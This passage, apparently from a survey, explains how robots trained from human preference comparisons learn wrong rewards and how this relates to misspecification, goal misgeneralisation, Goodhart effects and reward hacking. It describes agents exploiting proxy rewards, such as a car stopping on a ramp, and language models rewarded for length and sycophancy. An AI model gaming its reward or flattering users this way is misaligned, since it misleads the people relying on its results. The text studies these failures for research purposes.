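The ensemble helped a good deal in the first case but hardly at all in the other two. The calibrated limit succeeded in every run, but the copied policy earned more in all three cases without using the learned reward. With the human labels, the calibration always turned off the planner's search. This protects the robot from a bad reward, but it also prevents the robot from using anything useful in the reward.

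The calibration rankings in the table came from the true return. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, because the rankings and the reward contained the same mistakes. It opened in all 10 when a second person ranked the pairs. Combining two remedies gave the best result with 500 labels. An ensemble trained partly on labels of the planner's own runs earned 975, more than the copied policy.

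Some methods treat disagreement as a reason to explore. *UBP2* (2026) does this while the robot is still collecting comparisons, and *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) raises the reward where its networks disagree. It also resets networks that predict new labels badly, which helps keep the ensemble diverse. This optimism is dangerous without further labels, because a person can no longer correct the reward after seeing the unfamiliar behaviour. Bakshi and Bose's planner, inspired by UBP2, earned only 68 on the plate task and never succeeded.

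### Robot access, human time and risk

Repeated comparisons need a robot that can keep practising and a person who can keep answering. At ten steps per second, each round of 100 batches of feeding practice would take about 53 hours, and 50 rounds would take about 111 days. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization, the training algorithm used for feeding, as too sample-inefficient for real-world robot learning. The practice would therefore have to happen in simulation.

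Shankar and colleagues' participants made about 82 comparisons an hour. At that pace, labelling all 3,285 pairs from one round would take 40 hours. If the person never made a mistake, inserting the new runs into a ranked chain would take about ten questions per run, or roughly 60 hours for all 500. IMPEC's budget of 300 questions would take under four hours, and the 100 calibration pairs a little over an hour. With the same 30-minute limit, even the calibration pairs would need several sessions.

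Penalties and ensembles need no further preference answers during training, but the designer still has to choose their strength. Without the true reward, that would mean comparing the behaviour of several trained policies, some of which may be bad.

On a real robot, collecting preferences about the current policy means running it before anyone has judged it. In the feeding study, the first such policy pushed the spoon into the patient's head. A designer can show simulated runs instead, or runs predicted by a learned model of the arm, as Liu and colleagues did for scratching. That protects the patient during labelling, but the simulation may not match how that patient sits or moves. The first trials on the real robot therefore need low limits on speed and force, and someone ready to stop the arm.

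## Does it help to ask people for reasons or direct their attention?

A comparison provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person chose that option. A person who also named which one of the feeding task's 40 inputs decided the choice could add up to 5.3 bits ($\log_2 40$).

### Naming the feature that mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. They tried this on a simulated car, whose reward was a weighted sum of seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. Write $\theta_f$ for the weight of feature $f$, $\Delta\Phi_f$ for how much the two runs differ in it, and $\beta$ for how reliably the person answers. The assumed probability of naming $f$ is

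$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|}}$$

People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs between the runs. If someone cares most about speed but both cars drove equally fast, they will probably name something else.

Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. In new traffic situations, they chose the driving based on the extra answers 74% of the time. In a small pilot, comparisons with the extra question were also more reliable, with an estimated $\beta$ of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two runs whose rewards differ by 0.5, that would raise the share of correct answers from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues suggest the pairs may simply have been easier, because their method selected runs that differed in only a few features.

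Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from the features people don't mention. Suppose a forager prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, and doesn't mention weight. The method swaps the two mushrooms' weights, keeps the label and adds the new pair to the training data. A reward that fit the original label only because of weight would get the new one wrong. The method swaps the weights only within that pair, so it doesn't assume that weight never matters.

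In an online study with 36 people, this produced more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons. Participants who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but those who judged every feature separately took longer. Both methods need a list of features that people understand, and both treat the reward as a sum of separate contributions from those features.

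### Turning a reason into a direction

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (ICLR 2026) replaces the feature list with ordinary sentences. Its method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason such as "the cube is larger" to a preference label. A pretrained language model turns the sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions.

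The same language model produces an embedding $\theta$ of the task description and an embedding $\psi$ of the reason. A trainable network produces an embedding $\phi$ of the robot's run, and the reward is the inner product $\phi\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the run's embedding into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

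The reward splits in the same way, into $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. Here is an example with two dimensions, where $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$:

| Run | Embedding $\phi$ | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picks up the larger cube | (5, 3) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Robot picks up the smaller cube | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

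Ordinary preference learning would explain the person's preference for the larger cube by the difference in total reward, 4.4. ReCouPLe's *reason loss* applies the Bradley-Terry formula only to the part of the reward along the reason. That part differs by 3.2, which gives the person's choice a probability of 0.96.

A *consistency loss* stops the remainder from accounting for the choice. Its strict version penalises the squared difference between the remaining rewards, here $1.2^2 = 1.44$, so training pulls them together. A looser version lets them differ but penalises the network unless the difference along the reason is clearly larger, and it adds the ordinary loss on the total. The strict version suits data in which one reason decides nearly every comparison, while the looser one makes more sense when the runs also differ in other ways that affect the reward.

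The network could satisfy both losses by basing the whole reward on the reason and ignoring other aspects of the task. A *ratio loss* therefore penalizes the network when the reason's share of the reward exceeds a set limit. For the larger cube in the example, that share is 69%.

### Cubes with swapped colours

In the main test, a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks, so within each task colour predicts the right choice as well as size does. For each task, the researchers paired 1,000 runs with the larger cube against runs with the smaller one, then tested the learned reward on pairs with the colours swapped. One version of the experiment gave the network measurements of each cube's colour, size and position, and the other gave it camera images. The table shows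 accuracy on the swapped pairs. In every row except the first, the methods trained on two tasks at once.

| Method | Picking, measurements | Placing, measurements | Picking, images | Pushing, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.167 | 0.610 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.167 | 0.673 |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.290 | 0.813 |
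| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.987 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.433 | 0.927 |

With the original colours, the one-task reward ranked 98% of the picking pairs correctly from measurements, about the same as the feeding reward's test accuracy. With the colours swapped, it ranked only 54% correctly. The image-based reward fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, so it usually followed the colour.

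Strict ReCouPLe raised the picking accuracy from 0.540 to 0.820 with measurements and from 0.167 to 0.707 with images. The baselines were trained on one task without reasons, so these gains combine the effects of the reasons and the second task. Adding only the second task (second row) raised accuracy from 0.540 to 0.600 with measurements and did not improve it with images, so most of the gain comes from the way ReCouPLe uses the reasons.

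The second task is probably still essential. The network that embeds the robot's runs initially has no link between the phrase "the cube is larger" and anything in those runs. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along the reason's vector and satisfy all three losses. Because the larger cube is red in picking and blue in placing, only size fits the reason in both tasks. The main results don't include ReCouPLe trained on a single task, which would have tested this directly.

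Using a reason as an extra training target, a method adapted from Peng and colleagues, helped much less than ReCouPLe did. ReCouPLe's advantage seems to come from its consistency loss. Without that loss, its average accuracy on swapped pairs from measurements fell from about 0.87 to 0.73.

ReCouPLe did not always score highest. With four tasks and measurements, its strict version scored 0.860 on pulling, below both the extra-target method (0.913) and training on the same four tasks without reasons (0.907). These are averages over three seeds, so the gap may be partly chance.

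A person doesn't have to explain every choice. Strict ReCouPLe scored 0.783 on picking when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, compared with 0.820 when all did. Reasons also seem to help more than additional labels. Accuracy was 0.733 with 200 comparisons per task, all with reasons, and 0.693 with ten times as many comparisons but no reasons.

Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often than policies trained on rewards learned without reasons. But the researchers used offline reinforcement learning, which stays close to recorded behaviour, so this is a milder test of the reward than the feeding experiment.

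All the experiments were simulated, and a program supplied the reasons. In the cube tasks the reason was always correct. In a second set of tasks, with several possible reasons, the program usually picked the reward component that most favoured the better run. Using sixteen paraphrases of the cube reason did no harm, and picking accuracy rose to 0.867. But a patient might give a reason that is wrong, or so vague ("it felt safer") that it fits many features. The losses would then push the network to predict the choice from the wrong feature, which could be worse than a random labelling error because it would affect every pair with that reason.

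### Features that a teacher neglected

A person can also leave out something important because they weren't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study this problem in learning from demonstrations, where a person guides the robot's arm through the task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table may keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot may then treat the laptop as irrelevant.

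The usual model has one rationality constant $\beta$ for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ over the run and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the probability, so someone who cares a lot about the laptop but paid no attention to it ($\theta_i = 2$, $\beta_i = 0$) gives the same kind of demonstrations as someone who paid attention but doesn't care ($\theta_i = 0$, $\beta_i = 2$). Collecting more of these demonstrations can't show which is the case.

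Demonstrations can still show which features to ask about. When people actively control a feature, its value changes little from one demonstration to the next. Suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 45 and 30 centimetres, a variance of about 308. To judge whether that is high, the method simulates many demonstrators who control the distance and many who ignore it, and records the average variance in each group. If the averages were 25 for those who control it and 400 for those who ignore it, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. The method calculates how likely it is that the person neglected each possible combination of features, and selects the most probable combination.

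High variance still fits both explanations, so the method needs other information. A language model first removes features a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says which remaining feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When fitting the reward, the method gives the neglected feature a low $\beta_i$ in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations, and does the opposite for the other features.

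Using a real robot arm, twelve people each gave three demonstrations per task in each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The change in true reward, as a fraction of the range across all test runs, was +0.021 with the explanation, −0.018 with no guidance and −0.016 after watching the robot.

However, only the explanation condition used the separate attention values. When the researchers applied these values to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they removed them from the explanation condition, its change fell to −0.017. The explanation therefore helped mainly because the robot could assume what the person had focused on. The explanation's wording was also ambiguous: after hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants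 kept the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

### Questions about neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same researchers, uses the diagnosis to choose comparisons. It starts from the problem that poor demonstrations can make a robot confident about the wrong things. If the robot has concluded that people don't mind a knife near them, its first few questions may only undo that mistake.

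Their remedy is an *informed prior*, a corrected starting belief about the reward's weights. They summarise what the demonstrations suggest about the weights as a bell-shaped distribution, then edit it separately for each group of features. *Precision* is the inverse of the variance, so at zero precision the robot considers every value of a weight equally plausible.

| Group of features | Expected weight | Precision |
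|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Taken from the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Higher when a language model is more confident that the feature is irrelevant |

To set the last entry, the method queries the language model ten times about whether a feature is irrelevant. If eight of the answers are yes, the precision is 0.8 times the median for the well-demonstrated features. The robot then selects its questions by information gain, as in the methods for choosing informative comparisons. Nearly all of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so it asks about runs that differ in those.

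The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then assumes that the answer depends only on that feature and treats the person's attention to all others as zero.

Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to pick the best 20 of about 10,000 test runs, then averaged the true reward of those 20. Over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior beat ordinary active preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance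 to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was neglected, they helped at first, but the score began to fall after a few questions. Each answer concerned only the neglected feature, so the estimate of its weight kept growing. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so if the neglected feature's weight grows to 0.95, the others can have a combined length of at most 0.31, even if the demonstrations had conveyed them well. Telling people to focus on one feature therefore gives the robot no information about how to balance it against the rest.

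The robot can also get the diagnosis wrong. If it classifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards what it learned about that feature and has to ask again.

The robot received the correct diagnosis in the user study. Twelve people answered comparison questions about the coffee task under four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten questions after simulated demonstrations that neglected the laptop and ten after simulated demonstrations that neglected the person. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly and by similar amounts, and combining them improved it more than expected from their separate effects.

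Participants better understood the purpose of questions that came with explanations and found them easier to answer. Their average workload was about 17 on a 0–100 scale with explanations and 25 without. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no significant preference for explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a difficulty that also appeared in simulation.

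The researchers told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. They then scored the learned reward against those instructions. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned goal more efficiently, but not how well the method works for their own preferences. Scoring also involved selecting from existing runs, so a learned reward that is badly wrong about unfamiliar movements could still score high.

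### Editing the scene

A person could also break a misleading correlation without words. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people change the scene while the robot repeats the same movement. Suppose an arm passes 5 centimetres from a laptop and 10 centimetres from a cup. If someone pulls the arm 20 centimetres away, both distances might increase, to 25 and 30 centimetres, so the robot can't tell which object mattered. If they move the laptop instead, only its distance changes, to 25 centimetres. The arm's path, posture and speed stay the same, so they can't explain why the new scene is better.

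Their method, FERRET, learns from sequences of such changes that run from a severe problem to a mild one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a cost that falls along each sequence. One version of the network, the relational model, receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as whether a cup is open. In these relative coordinates, moving an object to the left is equivalent to moving the hand to the right, so the network can learn from either kind of correction.

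In the most relevant test, a cup was beside a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. When the corrections moved the robot, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop, the relational model came close to the correct cost function, while two other versions, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too large an area. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The robot moved past the laptop with open and closed cups, and the two versions that had to infer relations were the best at learning that a closed cup didn't matter.

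Ngui and colleagues created all the corrections themselves and left a user study to future work. All three of their scenarios involve a laptop. They compared the learned costs with the correct ones but did not train policies on the learned costs.

### From cubes and laptops to feeding and scratching

None of these studies tested feeding or scratching. The case where the spoon ends up behind the patient's head would be hard to correct with stated reasons. A person would probably say that one run was better because the spoon got closer to the mouth. ReCouPLe's network would have to learn what "closer" means from the recorded runs, in which the spoon usually got closer when it moved forward, so the network could encode forward movement along the reason's vector.

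The cube experiments avoided this problem by using tasks that reversed the colours. A feeding version might turn the patient around, so that the spoon reaches the mouth from the opposite side. Much of the benefit would then come from the new runs, even if people gave no reasons. Asking for reasons looks more promising for ruling out distractors, because a person is unlikely to mention the angle of the robot's fourth joint.

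The feature-based methods avoid the spoon error only if someone has supplied the distance from spoon to mouth as an input, as Merker and colleagues do with the distance to the laptop. In the scratching task, a weighted sum of movement, contact and force would reward the same movement equally on and off the itch, so the designer would still have to define what counts as a scratch.

The methods also require different amounts of time and effort from people. At the pace of Shankar and colleagues' participants with paralysis, ReCouPLe's 1,000 comparisons per task would take about 12 hours, not counting the time needed to give reasons. The ten questions per task in Merker and colleagues' user study would take about seven minutes at that pace. However, someone would first have to provide demonstrations, and many of these patients couldn't do so by guiding a robot arm.

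Scene edits suit the scratching failure because they could rule out the joint commands that the learned reward relied on. In a simulator, the designer could replay the same robot arm movement with the itch under the tool and then with the itch elsewhere on the person's arm. The commands would be identical in both runs, so they couldn't explain why the person preferred one run. For feeding, the designer could keep the spoon's path fixed and move the simulated head forward until the spoon ended up behind it. This would supply the comparison that the original data lacked. The designer would still have to think of these edits.

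## How does misidentification relate to reward misspecification in general?

A feeding robot can move competently and still do the wrong thing. An engineer may have written the wrong reward or trained the robot on too narrow a range of patients, or the robot may have learned to copy an expert by relying on the wrong cues. These failures can look alike to the patient, but the error enters at a different point in each, and better comparisons can't fix it if the comparisons weren't at fault.

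### Four ways for one robot to go wrong

Suppose an engineer writes the reward by hand as the negative distance between spoon and mouth, and forgets to penalize spilled food. The robot learns to swing the spoon to the mouth so fast that the food flies off. This reward is *misspecified*, because the formula itself scores an empty spoon at the mouth above a full one that arrives a second later.

The robot that carries the spoon behind the patient's head has a misidentified reward. Its engineer didn't write a reward function by hand, and the person who compared the recorded runs made every comparison correctly, but the network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth.

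A robot can also fail after training on the right reward. If every patient in training has their mouth in the same place, the robot may learn to bring the spoon to that place, and would then bring it to a taller patient's neck. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using a maze game, where a simulated mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right corner. In another game, the coin was at the end of the level during training, and when it was placed elsewhere, agents ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

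Finally, the robot can learn without any reward, by copying what an expert does in each state. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well but brakes badly on the road, because the light only comes on after someone has braked. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

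A feeding robot could make the same mistake with its motor speeds. The speeds fall as soon as the expert starts to slow down near the mouth, so the robot learns to slow down when its motors are already slow, and it never starts to slow down without the expert.

| Failure | What the engineer supplied | What the robot learned | Where the error entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | A hand-written reward that omits spilled food | To rush the spoon to the mouth | Writing the reward |
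| Reward misidentification | Correct comparisons of recorded runs | To keep moving the spoon past the mouth | Fitting the reward to the comparisons |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The right reward, and patients whose mouths were all in one place | To bring the spoon to that place | Training the policy on the reward |
| Causal confusion in imitation | Correct demonstrations | To slow down only when already slow | Fitting the policy to the demonstrations |

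An engineer can distinguish some of these failures by scoring the trained robot with the reward it was trained on. The robot that rushes and the robot that overshoots both score very well. The robot that feeds the taller patient's neck scores badly because its reward was correct. This test can't be used on the imitator, which has no training reward.

Causal confusion in imitation learning has the symptoms most like those of misidentification. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which one network also received the car's recent positions. It predicted held-out driving better than a network without them (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 against 0.99), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot. As with the feeding reward, a good score on held-out data did not reveal the problem.

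Their remedy doesn't transfer easily. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected states or by trying the resulting policies and measuring their true returns. The feeding robot's designer has no true returns to measure. Choosing inputs also wouldn't correct the signed difference.

### A learned reward becomes the specification

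Policy training works the same way whether an engineer wrote the reward or a network learned it. Once that training begins, a misidentified reward is therefore a misspecified one, because it gives the highest score to behaviour that nobody wants. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified if the policy the agent finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations, which covers both hand-written and learned rewards.

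A misidentified reward differs from other misspecified rewards because it is learned from a person's preferences instead of written by hand, and it can be wrong even when every preference label is correct. Checking the labels may therefore not reveal the error.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the *ideal objective*, which the designers have in mind, the *design objective*, which they use to build the system, and the *revealed objective*, which best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design objective and the system's behaviour.

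When a robot learns from preferences, either the learned reward or the human's comparisons could count as the design objective. If it is the learned reward, the spoon behind the head is a case of misspecification, since the robot does whatever earns the highest learned reward. If it is the comparisons, which are all the person supplied, the design objective was right and the system as a whole generalised wrongly. Tien and colleagues separate their problem from goal misgeneralisation because goal misgeneralisation assumes that the true reward is present throughout training. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts explicitly learned reward models among a system's internal goals. It gives the example of a planner with a biased reward model, where a better model of the world could make goal misgeneralisation worse because the planner would pursue the wrong goal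 more competently.

Both uses of the terms are defensible, but whether the true reward is present during training matters in practice. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. As the agent became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing because it was still training on the true reward. The feeding robot's learned reward rises when it first overshoots the mouth, so further training makes the error worse.

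### Are incomplete data a faulty specification?

One could object that the engineer who collected the comparisons did make a mistake in choosing which runs to record, because those runs contained too little evidence about what happens behind the head. If data are how one specifies a task to a learning system, then missing data leave the task under-specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lends this view some support by describing goal misspecification as "often due to under-specification".

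The engineer could have done better. But if that made the problem misspecification, goal misgeneralisation would be misspecification too, because a maze with the cheese always in one corner is also an incomplete set of training data. So would most failures of learning systems in new situations, and the term would no longer help anyone find the fault. Shah and colleagues avoid this by separating incorrect feedback from feedback that is correct but fits several goals.

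Misspecification differs from misidentification in that what the engineer supplied conflicts with the intended behaviour. A reward without a term for spills is misspecified because it gives a careful robot a lower score than a hasty one. The comparisons in the feeding data have no such conflict, because the true reward would have fitted every error-free label perfectly if the network had learned it.

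Training can produce the wrong goal or reward even when the data contains evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, in games so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Yet in training it had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so it had the information needed to tell the goals apart. Similarly, the scratching reward ranked almost 5% of its own training pairs wrongly, so the labels contained evidence against it.

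The objection is stronger when the engineer leaves out an input. Without food measurements, the reward network couldn't represent the true reward, however many runs the engineer recorded. That is much closer to forgetting to include spills in a reward formula, although the person's answers were still correct.

### Wrong formulas and more capable agents

In January 2022, three months before Tien and colleagues first posted their study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, published a similar study of hand-written rewards. They wrote nine wrong rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three types:

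| Type of error | Example from the traffic task | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: measured in too small an area | Speed only near the point where cars merge | 1 | 1 |

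Pan and colleagues then trained policy networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

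For example, in the traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a busy highway, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Suppose the 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, but all 21 travel at 25 when the agent's car joins them. If the agent stops on the ramp forever, the average is $(20 \times 30 + 0)/21$, or about 28.6, which is higher than the 25 it gets by merging. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop, which left the passengers stuck.

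Other increases in capability had similar effects. Finer control over the cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. An Atari agent at first improved under both rewards, but longer training eventually harmed it. Greater capability wasn't always harmful, though. In Riverraid, when the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and earned more points.

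A proxy reward could look sound on ordinary runs and still lead to bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true returns over 30 runs per agent and found a positive correlation in most of the failures. High test accuracy gives the same false reassurance about a learned reward. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report did little better than chance on at least one task.

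The researchers wrote all nine rewards to be wrong, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often hand-written rewards go wrong. Their three types of error also describe misidentified rewards fairly well, because they classify what is wrong with a reward regardless of whether a person wrote it or a network learned it. Using signed difference in place of distance is an ontological error, and so is ignoring spilled food.

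Later work extended the question to learned rewards. Tien and colleagues, inspired by Pan and colleagues, varied the size of the reward network and got mixed results. Bakshi and Bose's plate-sliding task is closer to Pan and colleagues' work, because the reward stayed the same and the true return fell when the planner searched more.

### When is a reward safe to maximise?

Pan and colleagues had to train agents to find out which proxies were harmful. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether one could know in advance that a proxy is safe. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. With $J$ for a policy's average return, this means that there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

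$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their main theorem is that almost every pair of rewards is hackable if the robot can choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value.

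They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, this proxy is safe, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy value and a lower true value than another. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose randomly whether to clean a room. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

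The theorem still applies if the robot is restricted to policies that are close to the best possible, or that almost always take the same action in each state. Restricting it to a finite list of policies avoids the theorem and guarantees that some useful safe proxy exists.

The proofs cover tasks with finitely many states and actions, while a robot arm's positions and movements are continuous. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

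This definition is too strict to pick out misidentified rewards. The feeding reward whose robot succeeded in 97.3% of runs is almost certainly hackable too, since otherwise it would have to rank every possible policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition also counts behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find.

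Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls this less strict than the 2022 definition. Hacking in this sense still differs from misidentification, because Tien and colleagues compare their robot with one trained on the true reward rather than with a base policy. Many of the recorded actions were random, so a robot could feed patients badly and still do better than the recorded runs. If those runs are the base policy, its reward would be misidentified but not hacked.

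### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score.
- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to unusual conditions in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
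- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

They describe three forms of causal effect. In the first, someone changes a common cause of the measure and the goal, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and two tests then correlate less. In the second, someone changes a variable between the goal and the measure. In the third, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades.

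The spinning arm in Reacher comes closest to changing the measure directly, because its joint speed raised the learned reward without bringing the fingertip to the target.

The spoon behind the head is better described as an extremal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *model insufficiency* for a learned relation that is roughly accurate in the region people observed but fails in the region optimisation reaches. Their example from machine learning is a simple curve that fits the observed region because the terms it leaves out are small there. The signed difference similarly fits when the spoon is in front of the mouth.

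A causal Goodhart effect can occur without any mistake about causes. For example, someone who understands the wind perfectly may still slow it down by building many windmills in a windy valley. Causal confusion, by contrast, is a mistake about which inputs matter, and it may do no harm until a policy acts on it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is very large. Test accuracy is a poor guide to that tail. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The feeding robot's error resembles the strong form, because every centimetre further behind the head raises the learned reward and lowers the true one.

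### Reward models for language models

Developers also use learned rewards to train language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score highly. Length is often the misleading feature, as joint speed was in Reacher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers may be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

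*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable a response really is, $s$ is a feature that only accompanied acceptable responses in the preference data, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $q$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$. A response with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$ scores 0.55, while a worse one with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$ scores 0.70. Training then favours the worse response.

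Several recent methods try to remove $s$. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model so that its predictions stay the same when an irrelevant aspect of the input changes. The study reports less bias from length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and two other sources. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's representation of a response into causal and non-causal parts.

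One of its tests compares the rewards predicted for preferred responses of different lengths in a set of mathematics problems. The baseline reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer responses, whereas the usual concern is that reward models favor them. The new model's scores depended on length much less. Another test adds the same prefix to both responses in some pairs, which shouldn't change which one is better. Like the saliency maps and hand-made inputs used on robot rewards, these tests don't show how much harm the wrong feature does once a policy trains on the reward. The study calls the length effect only a plausible contributor to reward hacking.

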